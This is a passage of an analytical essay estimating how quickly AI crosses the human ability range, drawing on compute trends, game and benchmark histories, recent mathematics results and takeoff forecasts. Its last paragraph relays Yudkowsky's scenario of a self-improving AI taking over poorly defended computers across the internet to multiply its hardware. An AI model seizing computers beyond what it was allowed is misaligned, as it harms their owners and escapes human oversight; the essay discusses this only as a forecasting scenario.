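The slope *k* is how much the score rises when compute grows and the algorithms stay the same, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that one developer trained with the same methods and data. Within such a family *b* is constant, so any difference in score comes from compute. They had enough data on three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series and each with four models. Their average slope was 0.168.

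They used that slope to calculate *b* for other models. Among models that advanced the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on twelve LLaMA models. The slope from the first LLaMA family implies progress by a factor of five a year, the slope from LLaMA 2 a factor of four, and the much flatter slope from LLaMA 3.1 a factor of twenty. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, their estimates range from no progress to a factor of fifty a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, two orders of magnitude would then take 0.8 to 2.9 years, and four would take 1.7 to 5.7 years.

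They also followed the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of those with the highest scores. That gave a factor of nine a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The table's lower assumption, a factor of three a year, is at the bottom of this range.

Most other estimates also show fast progress. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* argues that efficiency gains have added roughly as much to effective compute as growth in resources. If resources supply 0.70 OOM a year, the total is 1.4 OOM a year and the crossing takes 1.4 to 2.9 years. That analysis leaves out improvements in later training and in how models use compute when they answer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the efficiency gain at several times a year, possibly ten or more, but warns that existing estimates rest on limited data and "dubious statistical assumptions".

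*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a much higher figure, which would cut the crossing time to between 0.8 and 1.6 years. But catch-up progress measures how fast the compute needed to match a level AI has already reached falls, and the crossing time depends on the first AI to reach each level. Later developers have advantages that the first one lacked, such as being able to train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation). Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for the related reason that the compute of the final training run leaves out what went into the larger model.

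Adding the two growth rates also assumes that they are independent, which they probably aren't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress then comes from larger training runs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model a different link, in which investment in compute also produces better algorithms. In either case, the thirtyfold rate in the table describes a period when both inputs were growing, and it would be a mistake to assume that one would keep growing at its old rate if the other stopped.

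*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from Epoch AI, raises the possibility that growth could slow once the top labs hold most of the world's chips. Growth could also speed up as AI does more of the research, which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish considers possible, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### Anthropic's figures for its own models

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so outsiders have to estimate many of them. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

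Grok 4, a 2025 model, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 that year. The Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with under 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute must therefore have beaten Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its compute.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get under 10²⁶ by leaving out the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest Claude models could still exceed 10²⁶. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and has now lowered that guess.

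The effect on the divisor depends on how the errors changed over time. If outsiders always overestimated compute by the same factor, the estimated growth rate is still correct. If they overestimated recent models more than older ones, frontier training compute grew less than fivefold a year. If it grew threefold a year, a crossing on training compute alone would take 4.2 to 8.4 years instead of 2.9 to 5.7.

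The estimate from effective compute hardly changes, though, because if compute grew more slowly, algorithms must have improved faster to produce the same models. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier score rose by 0.55 a year, which at their average slope takes 1.42 OOMs of effective compute, whether from larger training runs or better algorithms. If frontier training runs had not grown at all, algorithms would have supplied all 1.42 OOMs, a 26-fold improvement every year, and the crossing would still take 1.4 to 2.8 years. Anyone who lowers the growth of compute after reading Kaplan but leaves algorithmic progress at sixfold a year will get a crossing time that is too long.

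Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. In Ho and colleagues' data, algorithms account for 0.297 of the annual 0.55, just over half. Kaplan's disclosure suggests the true share is higher, at least for Anthropic.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains that, besides training runs, developers need it for experiments and for generating training data. This helps explain how Anthropic's spending could grow fourfold a year while most of its training runs stayed below 10²⁶. The same article reports Kaplan's prediction that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

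If raw compute is a poor guide, we have to infer effective compute from how well models perform, and different measures of performance give different estimates. One measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. We would therefore infer clear growth in effective compute from the index but almost none from the losses.

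In 2026 the disagreement reversed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Capability indexes did not speed up to match. The indexes are the better choice for a question about human ability, since a crossing is about what the finished AI can do.

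### A narrow range or fast growth

The first and last rows of the table use the same distance between the village idiot and Einstein but different growth rates for effective compute. If a developer has a fixed budget and fixed algorithms and benefits only from cheaper chips, effective compute grows by 0.17 OOM a year and the crossing takes 12 to 24 years. In the other row, the crossing takes 1.4 to 2.7 years because companies spent more and researchers found better methods.

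Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the institute's capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same change on their own scale, from 0.352 a year to 0.689. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Covering that same distance would take three years at the earlier rate and about a year and a half at the later one.

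The small-step claim should therefore be judged by the range's width rather than its crossing time, and two to four OOMs is not obviously a small step. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of the leading models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, which is as large as a range of four OOMs. Suppose an AI at the bottom of the range costs $1 million to train. With the same chips and algorithms, an AI at the top would cost $100 million if the range is two OOMs wide. If the range is four OOMs wide, it would cost $10 billion, which seems too much for what Yudkowsky called engine tweaks.

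He could reply that compute is the wrong measure of distance between minds, and he may be right. But then a calculation in OOMs can't support his claim either.

### When both numbers come from the same models

Widths taken from past crossings can't be used because they make the calculation circular. The same problem can arise less visibly when the width and the growth rate both come from benchmark scores.

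Suppose, purely for illustration, that the human range runs from GPT-4's score to GPT-5's, a distance of 1.05. To express this in OOMs, we divide by the slope *k* and by ln 10, which converts natural logarithms to powers of ten. To get the growth of effective compute, we divide the annual gain of 0.55 by the same two numbers. The crossing time is then

(1.05 ÷ (*k* ln 10)) ÷ (0.55 ÷ (*k* ln 10)) = 1.05 ÷ 0.55 = 1.9 years.

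The slope cancels, so it makes no difference which LLaMA family we use:

| Slope *k* | Width (OOMs) | Growth (OOMs per year) | Crossing time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.168 (average) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The agreement in the last column reflects only that scores rise by 0.55 a year, because compute cancels out of the calculation. The answer may still be a good forecast, as extrapolations of steady trends often are, but it adds no evidence beyond the trend itself and doesn't measure how wide the range is. In the table, the width varies from 2.3 to 3.8 OOMs, a roughly thirtyfold difference in compute, while the crossing time stays the same.

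Using the flatter LLaMA 3.1 slope for the growth rate but not for the width causes an error in the opposite direction, making the crossing look too quick. With that slope, algorithms improve twentyfold a year and effective compute grows by two OOMs a year, so a range of two to four OOMs takes one to two years. But each OOM also adds less ability when the slope is flatter. If the width came from the average slope, we would have to widen it by a factor of 1.4, to between 2.8 and 5.6 OOMs, and the crossing would again take 1.4 to 2.8 years.

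Widths from AlphaGo Zero or from human brains avoid the circularity because they don't use the growth rate of language models, but they describe a different kind of system. Greenblatt's exam comparisons are partly independent, since they compare models with people and don't start from a crossing time. However, the trend used to calculate the growth rate also includes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Greenblatt had to estimate how much compute separates them.

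The LLaMA families come closest to a clean measurement, because methods stay fixed within each family while compute varies. Ho and colleagues scored them on benchmarks but did not place them in the distribution of human ability. Someone who gave the same benchmarks to a representative sample of people could measure the width from a single family, without using release dates.

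## Crossing times that have been observed

AI has gone from weak human play to the best human play in several games, and from an untrained person's accuracy to an expert's in recognizing pictures. We can measure how long these crossings took from their dates, without estimating the width of the human range or the growth of compute. Most of the older crossings took decades, while those by language models have taken a few years.

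### Games and pictures

AI Impacts (2020) dated five crossings in a series of short reports. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that used the same template, added limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's rating (1957) | Above the best human rating (2006) | 49 |
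| Draughts | Beats novices (about 1956) | Level with the world champion (1994) | about 38 |
| Go | Better than a beginner (by 1987) | Better than the top-ranked player (2017) | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beats someone new to the game (1998) | Beats a strong professional (2018) | about 20 |
| Limit poker | Better than average (1997) | Unbeatable (2015) | 18 |
| ImageNet pictures | Untrained volunteers (2012) | Trained annotator (2015) | 3 |

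Chess has the best records, because programs and people both have Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with the Bernstein program of 1957, which Hans Moravec placed at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, without giving a source. The crossing ends 49 years later, in 2006, with Rybka 1.2, whose rating of 2902 was higher than Garry Kasparov's 2851 and any other rating a human had reached by 2020. IBM's Deep Blue had defeated Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives almost the same end date, because it puts the program Shredder 9 past human level by 2005. An older AI Impacts page gave a crossing time of roughly forty years, because it started from a rating of 1300.

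On these figures, programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program reached 3558. Their rate of improvement changed little as they passed the world champion.

The dates for draughts are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts from a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956. One of the few clues to its strength is that IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points after the company demonstrated it to shareholders. The end date is 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before he withdrew through illness, and Chinook never won a match against him.

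Go programs took decades to get from beginner level to the top of the human range, but only months to get there from professional level. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts programs above human beginners by 1987 and above the best player in 2017, when AlphaGo defeated the top-ranked Ke Jie. Programs played at amateur level for most of those thirty years. Alexander recalls in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that in 1997 the best program needed an eleven-stone handicap to beat an eleven-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

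The start and end dates of the StarCraft crossing are both uncertain. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the start date on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. Those early programs played the original *StarCraft*, whereas AlphaStar played its sequel. AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa 5–0, but he seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings, so the win doesn't show that AlphaStar had passed the best human. Scientific American reported that critics thought the demonstration matches unfair. Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar compares less well with people when it is limited to giving commands no faster than they can.

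The quick crossing in the table is on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program gets five guesses at what each photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the bottom of the range at 81%, the median accuracy of five people it tested. It set the top at 94.9%, the accuracy of an annotator who had learned many of the categories. The neural network AlexNet passed the lower mark in 2012 with 84.7%, and a later network passed the upper mark in 2015 with 95.5%.

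Five acquaintances and one annotator cover little of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats that same annotator's error rate as average human performance. It puts a beginner at about double that rate and a superhuman program at half of it, which gives a crossing time of four years, from 2013 to 2017. The two estimates are close, but they cover different ranges of ability.

Crossings that began later tend to be shorter in the table. Some of that pattern would appear even if AI progress had never sped up, because AI Impacts did this work in 2020, and a crossing that began in 2012 could be listed only if it took eight years or less. Robots that handle objects, for example, have no entry because they were still at what the researchers called the fumbling and slow end of the human spectrum, and nobody could say when they would finish crossing it.

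No program before AlphaGo is a fair test of the calculation from training compute. Chess programs of Rybka's time got their strength mainly from hand-written rules and from searching through possible moves during play, so they had little or no training run to measure. A commenter on Alexander's essay explained that such programs improved steadily because each extra move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions to check, so computers that keep doubling in speed add depth at a constant rate.

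If computers doubled in speed every two years, they doubled 24 times during the 49 years of the chess crossing, a gain of more than seven orders of magnitude before counting any improvement in the programs. AlphaGo Zero went from strong human play to beyond the best human in less than two days of training. The amount of compute needed to cross the human range therefore depends on the method as well as the task, and an inefficient method can make the range look very wide.

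### How similar brains can perform so differently

Katja Grace, main author of the reports on chess, draughts and Go, took cases like these as evidence against a narrow human range. If the range were narrow, AI should reach it late and leave it quickly. But what seems to have been the first complete chess program, the Bernstein program, already played like a human beginner, so chess programs spent hardly any time below the human range. They then took half a century to cross it.

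People with nearly identical brains can still differ greatly in ability, and one possible explanation is that Einstein had fewer broken parts. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace 2015) illustrates this idea with a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car may simply have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon because the designers have already done nearly all the work of making the car fast. An enthusiast building a car from scratch might look at the yard and expect to match the fastest car soon after getting their own to crawl, but their car could still be two centuries of engineering away from a rocket.

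The broken fuel tank stands for harmful mutations. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them faster the more harm they do. These two processes reach a balance in which everyone carries some harmful mutations and some people carry more than others. The balance depends on how often mutations occur, how much harm they do and how strongly selection favours intelligence, not on how hard it would be for an engineer to improve the design. Human ability would therefore vary whether improvement was easy or hard, so the variation is little evidence for either.

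Grace allows that we could learn something about engineering from human variation if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely tied to the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human. Variation with other causes would also be more informative. For example, AI Impacts says that if some brains were much smarter because they spent more energy on thinking, this would suggest that scaling up a machine brings large gains.

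The mutation argument only removes a reason to expect a quick crossing. Grace's reason to expect a slow one comes from the record of the games.

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw that record, and in 2017 he tried several ways of reconciling the two. One of them relied on mutations. He usually likes such explanations, but thought this one left out animals. Even if mutations account for the difference between Einstein and an average person, he reasoned, the difference between an average person and a mouse should still be immeasurably greater.

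He suggested that chess may make poor use of the brain. He imagined a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of *Minecraft* blocks, but it performs only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. A bad chess player may be in her position, while a master may have somehow gained access to more of the brain's computing power. If so, the human range would be wide in chess and narrow in the tasks for which brains evolved.

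Alexander doubted this because of self-driving cars. Driving uses sight and movement, which brains are built for, yet in 2017 the cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst and best human drivers. ImageNet fits the idea better, since recognizing objects is also an old skill and AI crossed the human range in three years. But the trained annotator differed from the volunteers largely in having studied the categories, and that may instead explain why the two endpoints were close together.

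Alexander also considered whether AI ever has a single "human level". A self-driving car might have far better reflexes than any person but handle ice or stray animals far worse, so that its average falls inside the human range. He accepted that this happens, but found it surprising that the average would land there so often. One of his readers replied that people only hold contests in fields where both sides have a chance, and that nobody pits humans against computers at compiling spreadsheets. If that is right, the famous examples overrepresent tasks where AI crosses the human range slowly. AI Impacts had not looked into arithmetic, for instance, where machines surpassed people long ago.

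The last possibility is that the human range really is immense. Alexander invents a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to get from mouse to chimp and kept the same pace, it would need another 45 to reach Einstein, more than 37 of them between the village idiot and Einstein. He compares humans to whales, saying that most of the variation in size among animals is among whales, and that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do.

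He thought this explained all the data, though he found it shocking. It predicts that AI improving at a steady pace will take decades to cross the human range in science and common sense, as it did in chess. Language models have since improved much faster than that on technical questions.

### Language models beside human experts

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* compares language models with people on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built for models. The lab's researchers collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and entered each group of people in the database as if it were another model. The fitting procedure then gave each group a capability score. The researchers dated the crossings by drawing a straight line through the scores of the three best models at each point in time.

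| Human group | Capability score | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human (mostly paid online workers) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (well educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert (PhD-level specialist) | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

AI went from the level of the average human to that of the domain expert in two years and five months, within the predicted one to three years. The lab forecasts that getting from the average human to the top performer would take four years and ten months. This is a little slower than Greenblatt's overall figure implies. By that figure, an average person and the best of eight billion are about 5.3 OOMs apart, which should take 3.5 to 4.4 years at the two growth rates that include better algorithms.

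The human scores are the weak part of this work. Most groups have only two to four data points. The top performer's score comes from two results. The best player scored 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The average human's score also comes from two results, 88% on a set of school science questions and 34.5% on a broad academic test where guessing would earn 25%. One of the three scores for domain experts is an estimate by the people who wrote the test. The lab's 95% interval for the last crossing, May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out any error in the top performer's score.

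The ranking of the human groups also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The researchers removed eight of the original 38, mostly tests of common sense or simple puzzles that people find easy and AI found hard. When they put these back, the average human ranked above the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

This happened because different people had taken different tests. Online workers had mostly answered common-sense questions, which earn a lot of credit on a scale that rates questions as harder the more AI struggles with them. The experts had mostly answered hard science questions and missed some. As an experiment, the researchers filled in some of the missing scores by assuming that experts would get full marks wherever average people scored above 90%. Most expert groups then moved back above the average human, whose score still seemed implausibly high.

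A reader of the post objected that average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs, so AI can't have passed them. The researchers replied that their claim covers only closed technical questions like those in the benchmarks. On those questions, experts working under time limits did worse than the leading models.

The human scores also allow a rough measurement of the compute width that doesn't use release dates. At Ho and colleagues' average slope, a model's score rises by about 0.39 for each OOM of training compute. The average human and the domain expert are 1.99 apart on the lab's scale:

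1.99 ÷ 0.39 = 5.1 OOMs.

The same division puts the average human and the top performer about ten OOMs apart. The lab refitted the scale, which moved GPT-5's score from 2.65 to 2.81, so the slope may not carry over exactly, but both widths are well above two to four OOMs. This must be partly because these tests reward years of study. An online worker who scores close to chance on an academic exam lacks the specialist's education, whatever the difference in their intelligence. On this evidence, the distance was long, and the crossing was quick because AI improved very fast.

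No model seems to have passed the top performer yet, though the best are close. Epoch AI publishes a closely related index in different units, on which Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5 and GPT-5 scores 150. The lab puts Claude 3 Opus slightly above 1.54 and GPT-5 at 2.81, so one unit on its scale equals about 18.5 points on Epoch's. This conversion puts the top performer at about 182, give or take several points. The lab scored a committee of domain experts at 2.97, which converts to about 153, and Gemini 3 Pro reached that level in November 2025.

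A year later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace it would gain the remaining eight points by about June 2027. The whole crossing, from average human to top performer, would then take four and a half years.

### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

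AI has solved mathematical problems that every mathematician who tried them had failed to solve, which puts it above the top of the human range by a test that doesn't depend on benchmarks.

In June 2022, Google researchers reported that their language model Minerva solved about half of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Google says a computer science PhD student scored 40%, but on the hardest problems only. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-medal score of 35.

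In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of that year's 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to NDTV.

Solutions to famous open problems followed within months. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Alpöge found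 the proof by working with Claude.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as number theorists state it.

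| Date | What AI achieved | Years since June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | About half of a set of school competition problems | 0 |
| July 2024 | Silver-medal score at the Olympiad | 2.1 |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score | 3.1 |
| July 2026 | Perfect score | about 4 |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | 4.2 |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician's guidance | 4.4 |

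The full crossing therefore took a little over four years, which is longer than the predicted one to three and agrees better with the calculation for a wide range. By Greenblatt's overall figure, a weak member of a profession and the best of two million are 5.8 OOMs apart, and AI would cover that distance in 3.9 to 4.9 years at the two growth rates that include better algorithms. If we count from the silver medal instead, AI took just over two years to go from the level of an outstanding teenager to a Millennium Prize problem, and the shorter prediction looks right.

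The 2024 systems may have been weaker than their silver medal suggests, though. People had to translate the problems into formal language for them, and one solution took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The 2025 systems read the problems in ordinary language and kept to the time limit. Under conditions close to the contest's, then, AI went from no medal to gold in one year.

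Contest problems and research are also different tasks, and AI crosses the human range at different dates on different tasks. An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a talented teenager can find in an afternoon, whereas nobody knew whether the available methods could settle the Riemann hypothesis. Many gold medallists never prove an important theorem, and some great mathematicians never won a medal. The table puts research levels above contest levels on a single scale, but we don't know when AI reached the level of an ordinary research mathematician, which would be the natural starting point for measuring the crossing time in research.

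It is also doubtful whether one AI should get credit for the work of thousands. About 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, they worked for 880,000 hours in total, or about a century. A research effort on that scale is closer to a large community of mathematicians than to one person like Einstein, and it can succeed where any single member would fail. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

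The Riemann proof relied more on human direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt. November 2026 is therefore when a mathematician working with AI achieved what no mathematician had managed alone. Using OpenAI's results from September or October instead, which needed less human help, shortens the crossing by a month or two.

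## Years compared with the hours and days that were forecast

AI took a little over four years to get from school competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis, and about two and a half from the average human's benchmark scores to a domain expert's. Whether this is quick depends partly on what people expected. The best-known forecasts range from minutes to centuries, and the forecasters were not all predicting the same change.

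### What each forecaster timed

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson doubted it. Yudkowsky called this event "FOOM" and said it would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By the end, he thought, the AI would be far smarter than anything else and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the debate as a book in 2013.

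Yudkowsky's forecast starts from the beginning of the FOOM, not from the village idiot. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he expects the real FOOM to begin when an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. Few people could write that book, so by then the AI would have passed most of the human range. But in *What I Think, If Not Why*, from the same year, he says the starting point probably comes considerably earlier. In that case the AI might pass through much of the human range during the FOOM.

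In the same essay, Yudkowsky says that his argument doesn't need one-week speed and would still hold if a FOOM took two years. He converts durations into the number of steps a 2 GHz processor can take one after another, which is about 10¹⁵ in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century. On this scale, he calls the range from a week to a century "a narrow window". One to three years is therefore much slower than he forecast, but close to what he thought his argument allowed.

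Hanson replied that if the AI became visible halfway through a two-year FOOM, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unprecedented. Another reader pointed out that accelerating growth looks unimpressive for most of its course, so the AI might become visible much later than halfway.

Yudkowsky also made a prediction based on how narrow the window is. In a comment under *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that an AI that improves itself will miss "the human timescale keyhole" and be either so slow that it is stuck or so fast that it goes FOOM. A summary of his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* calls anything resembling human-scale progress unbelievably unlikely. A crossing of one to three years falls within the human timescale he expected such an AI to miss. But people have done much of the work of improving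 language models, so the models are not a clear case of AI improving itself, and his defenders deny that they are the right test.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky says that nobody can predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively, because there will be too many jumps, bottlenecks and lucky finds. A reader objected that he therefore couldn't allow an hour or a day and rule out six months. Yudkowsky answered that you can estimate how small a keyhole the asteroid Apophis must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where it will go. This argument had a weakness from the start, because the size of the keyhole depends on the unit of time. The range from a week to a century is a small target if you count in processor steps, but it covers most of the plausible outcomes if you count in the time it takes to run experiments or build data centres.

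Bostrom's fast, moderate and slow takeoffs all run from human-level AI to superintelligence, and he thought a fast or moderate one likely. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace restates his argument in ten steps and concludes that superintelligence follows human-level AI "within minutes to years". That range is so wide that only a very slow takeoff would contradict it. Bostrom's illustrative model shows thousandfold growth in 17.9 months, which falls in his moderate category of months or years.

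Scott Alexander used an example to illustrate the hard takeoff that Bostrom and others feared, though he wasn't predicting it. On 1 January, a toy AI is as smart as a cow. By 1 February, it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, but it took years to get there from school problems, which already require more intelligence than a cow has. In the example, AI becomes capable of both the proof and astronomical engineering within the same month, but real AI produced the proof while still nowhere near capable of astronomical engineering.

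Elsewhere, in 2016, Alexander called a takeoff fast if it took days or weeks. His example of a moderate takeoff was the quicker of two invented timelines, in which AI goes from village idiot to Einstein between 2050 and 2055. Language models took about five years to cover the same range in mathematics.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff for years, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one. Christiano reasoned that merely very powerful AI, which might for example raise growth to 50% a year, will come before incredibly powerful AI, and he expected the gap between the two to last years rather than months or decades.

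| Forecast | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI that can do AI theory, or earlier | Far smarter than anything else | Weeks or hours |
| Alexander's example | As smart as a cow | Riemann hypothesis and a ring around the sun | One month |
| Bostrom, fast | Human level | Superintelligence | Minutes to days |
| Bostrom, moderate | Human level | Superintelligence | Months or years |
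| Bostrom, slow | Human level | Superintelligence | Decades or centuries |
| Christiano | AI that brings about 50% growth | AI that brings 100% growth | Years |
| Calculation from compute | Village idiot | Einstein | One to three years |

By duration alone, one to three years is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, close to what Christiano expected, and 50 to 160 times longer than a week. But the forecasts don't all start from the same level of ability. Alexander's hard takeoff has to cross the whole human range in a month, so an AI that spends years in that range doesn't fit it. Bostrom starts measuring partway up the range, and Yudkowsky may start near the top. An AI could therefore take years to get from village idiot to textbook author and still go FOOM in a week afterwards.

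The agreement with Christiano is also weaker than it appears, because he defines takeoff by how fast the world economy doubles. The economy grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so by his measure takeoff has not begun. If superintelligence arrived before any four-year doubling, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, even if AI had spent several years crossing the human range first.

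### The growth a week would need

The division that gave one to three years also works in reverse. Fix the crossing time and solve for growth:

growth needed = width in OOMs ÷ crossing time.

Crossing two OOMs in a week requires a growth rate of 2 × 52 = 104 OOMs a year. The table compares this rate, and the rates for other crossing times, with 1.48 OOMs a year, the faster of the two recent growth rates of effective compute that include better algorithms.

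| Crossing time | OOMs per year for a width of 2 | OOMs per year for a width of 4 | Multiple of 1.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 | 4 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| One month | 24 | 48 | 16 to 32 |
| One week | 104 | 208 | 70 to 140 |
| One day | 730 | 1,460 | 490 to 990 |
| One hour | 17,520 | 35,040 | 12,000 to 24,000 |

At 1.48 OOMs a year, effective compute doubles about every 74 days. To cross two OOMs in a week, it would have to nearly double every day, and to cross four, nearly quadruple.

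The narrowest earlier estimate of the human range was half an OOM, for the distance from the median employee of an AI company to its best few researchers. Crossing that distance in a week would take growth of 26 OOMs a year, about 18 times the recent rate. The similarity between Einstein's brain and the village idiot's therefore can't by itself produce a crossing of days. Nearly all of the speed has to come from faster growth, which the diagram doesn't show.

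Yudkowsky's case for faster growth starts from a simple equation. If the rate of improvement depends on how good the AI already is, then

d*y*/d*t* = *my*,

and *y* grows exponentially. He thought that real self-improvement would probably either fizzle out or grow faster than this. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* complained that *m* can take any value, with no special value separating slow from fast, and asked why he did not estimate it. The complaint is fair. Growing by a factor of 100 takes 4.6 ÷ *m*. If *m* is 3.4 a year, which corresponds to 1.48 OOMs, this takes 1.4 years. If *m* is 240 a year, it takes a week. The same equation describes both, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

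*Hard Takeoff* does suggest where a jump might come from. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. He notes that our ancestors' brains grew fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. That increase is 3.7 OOMs, near the top of the two-to-four OOM estimate for the width of the human range.

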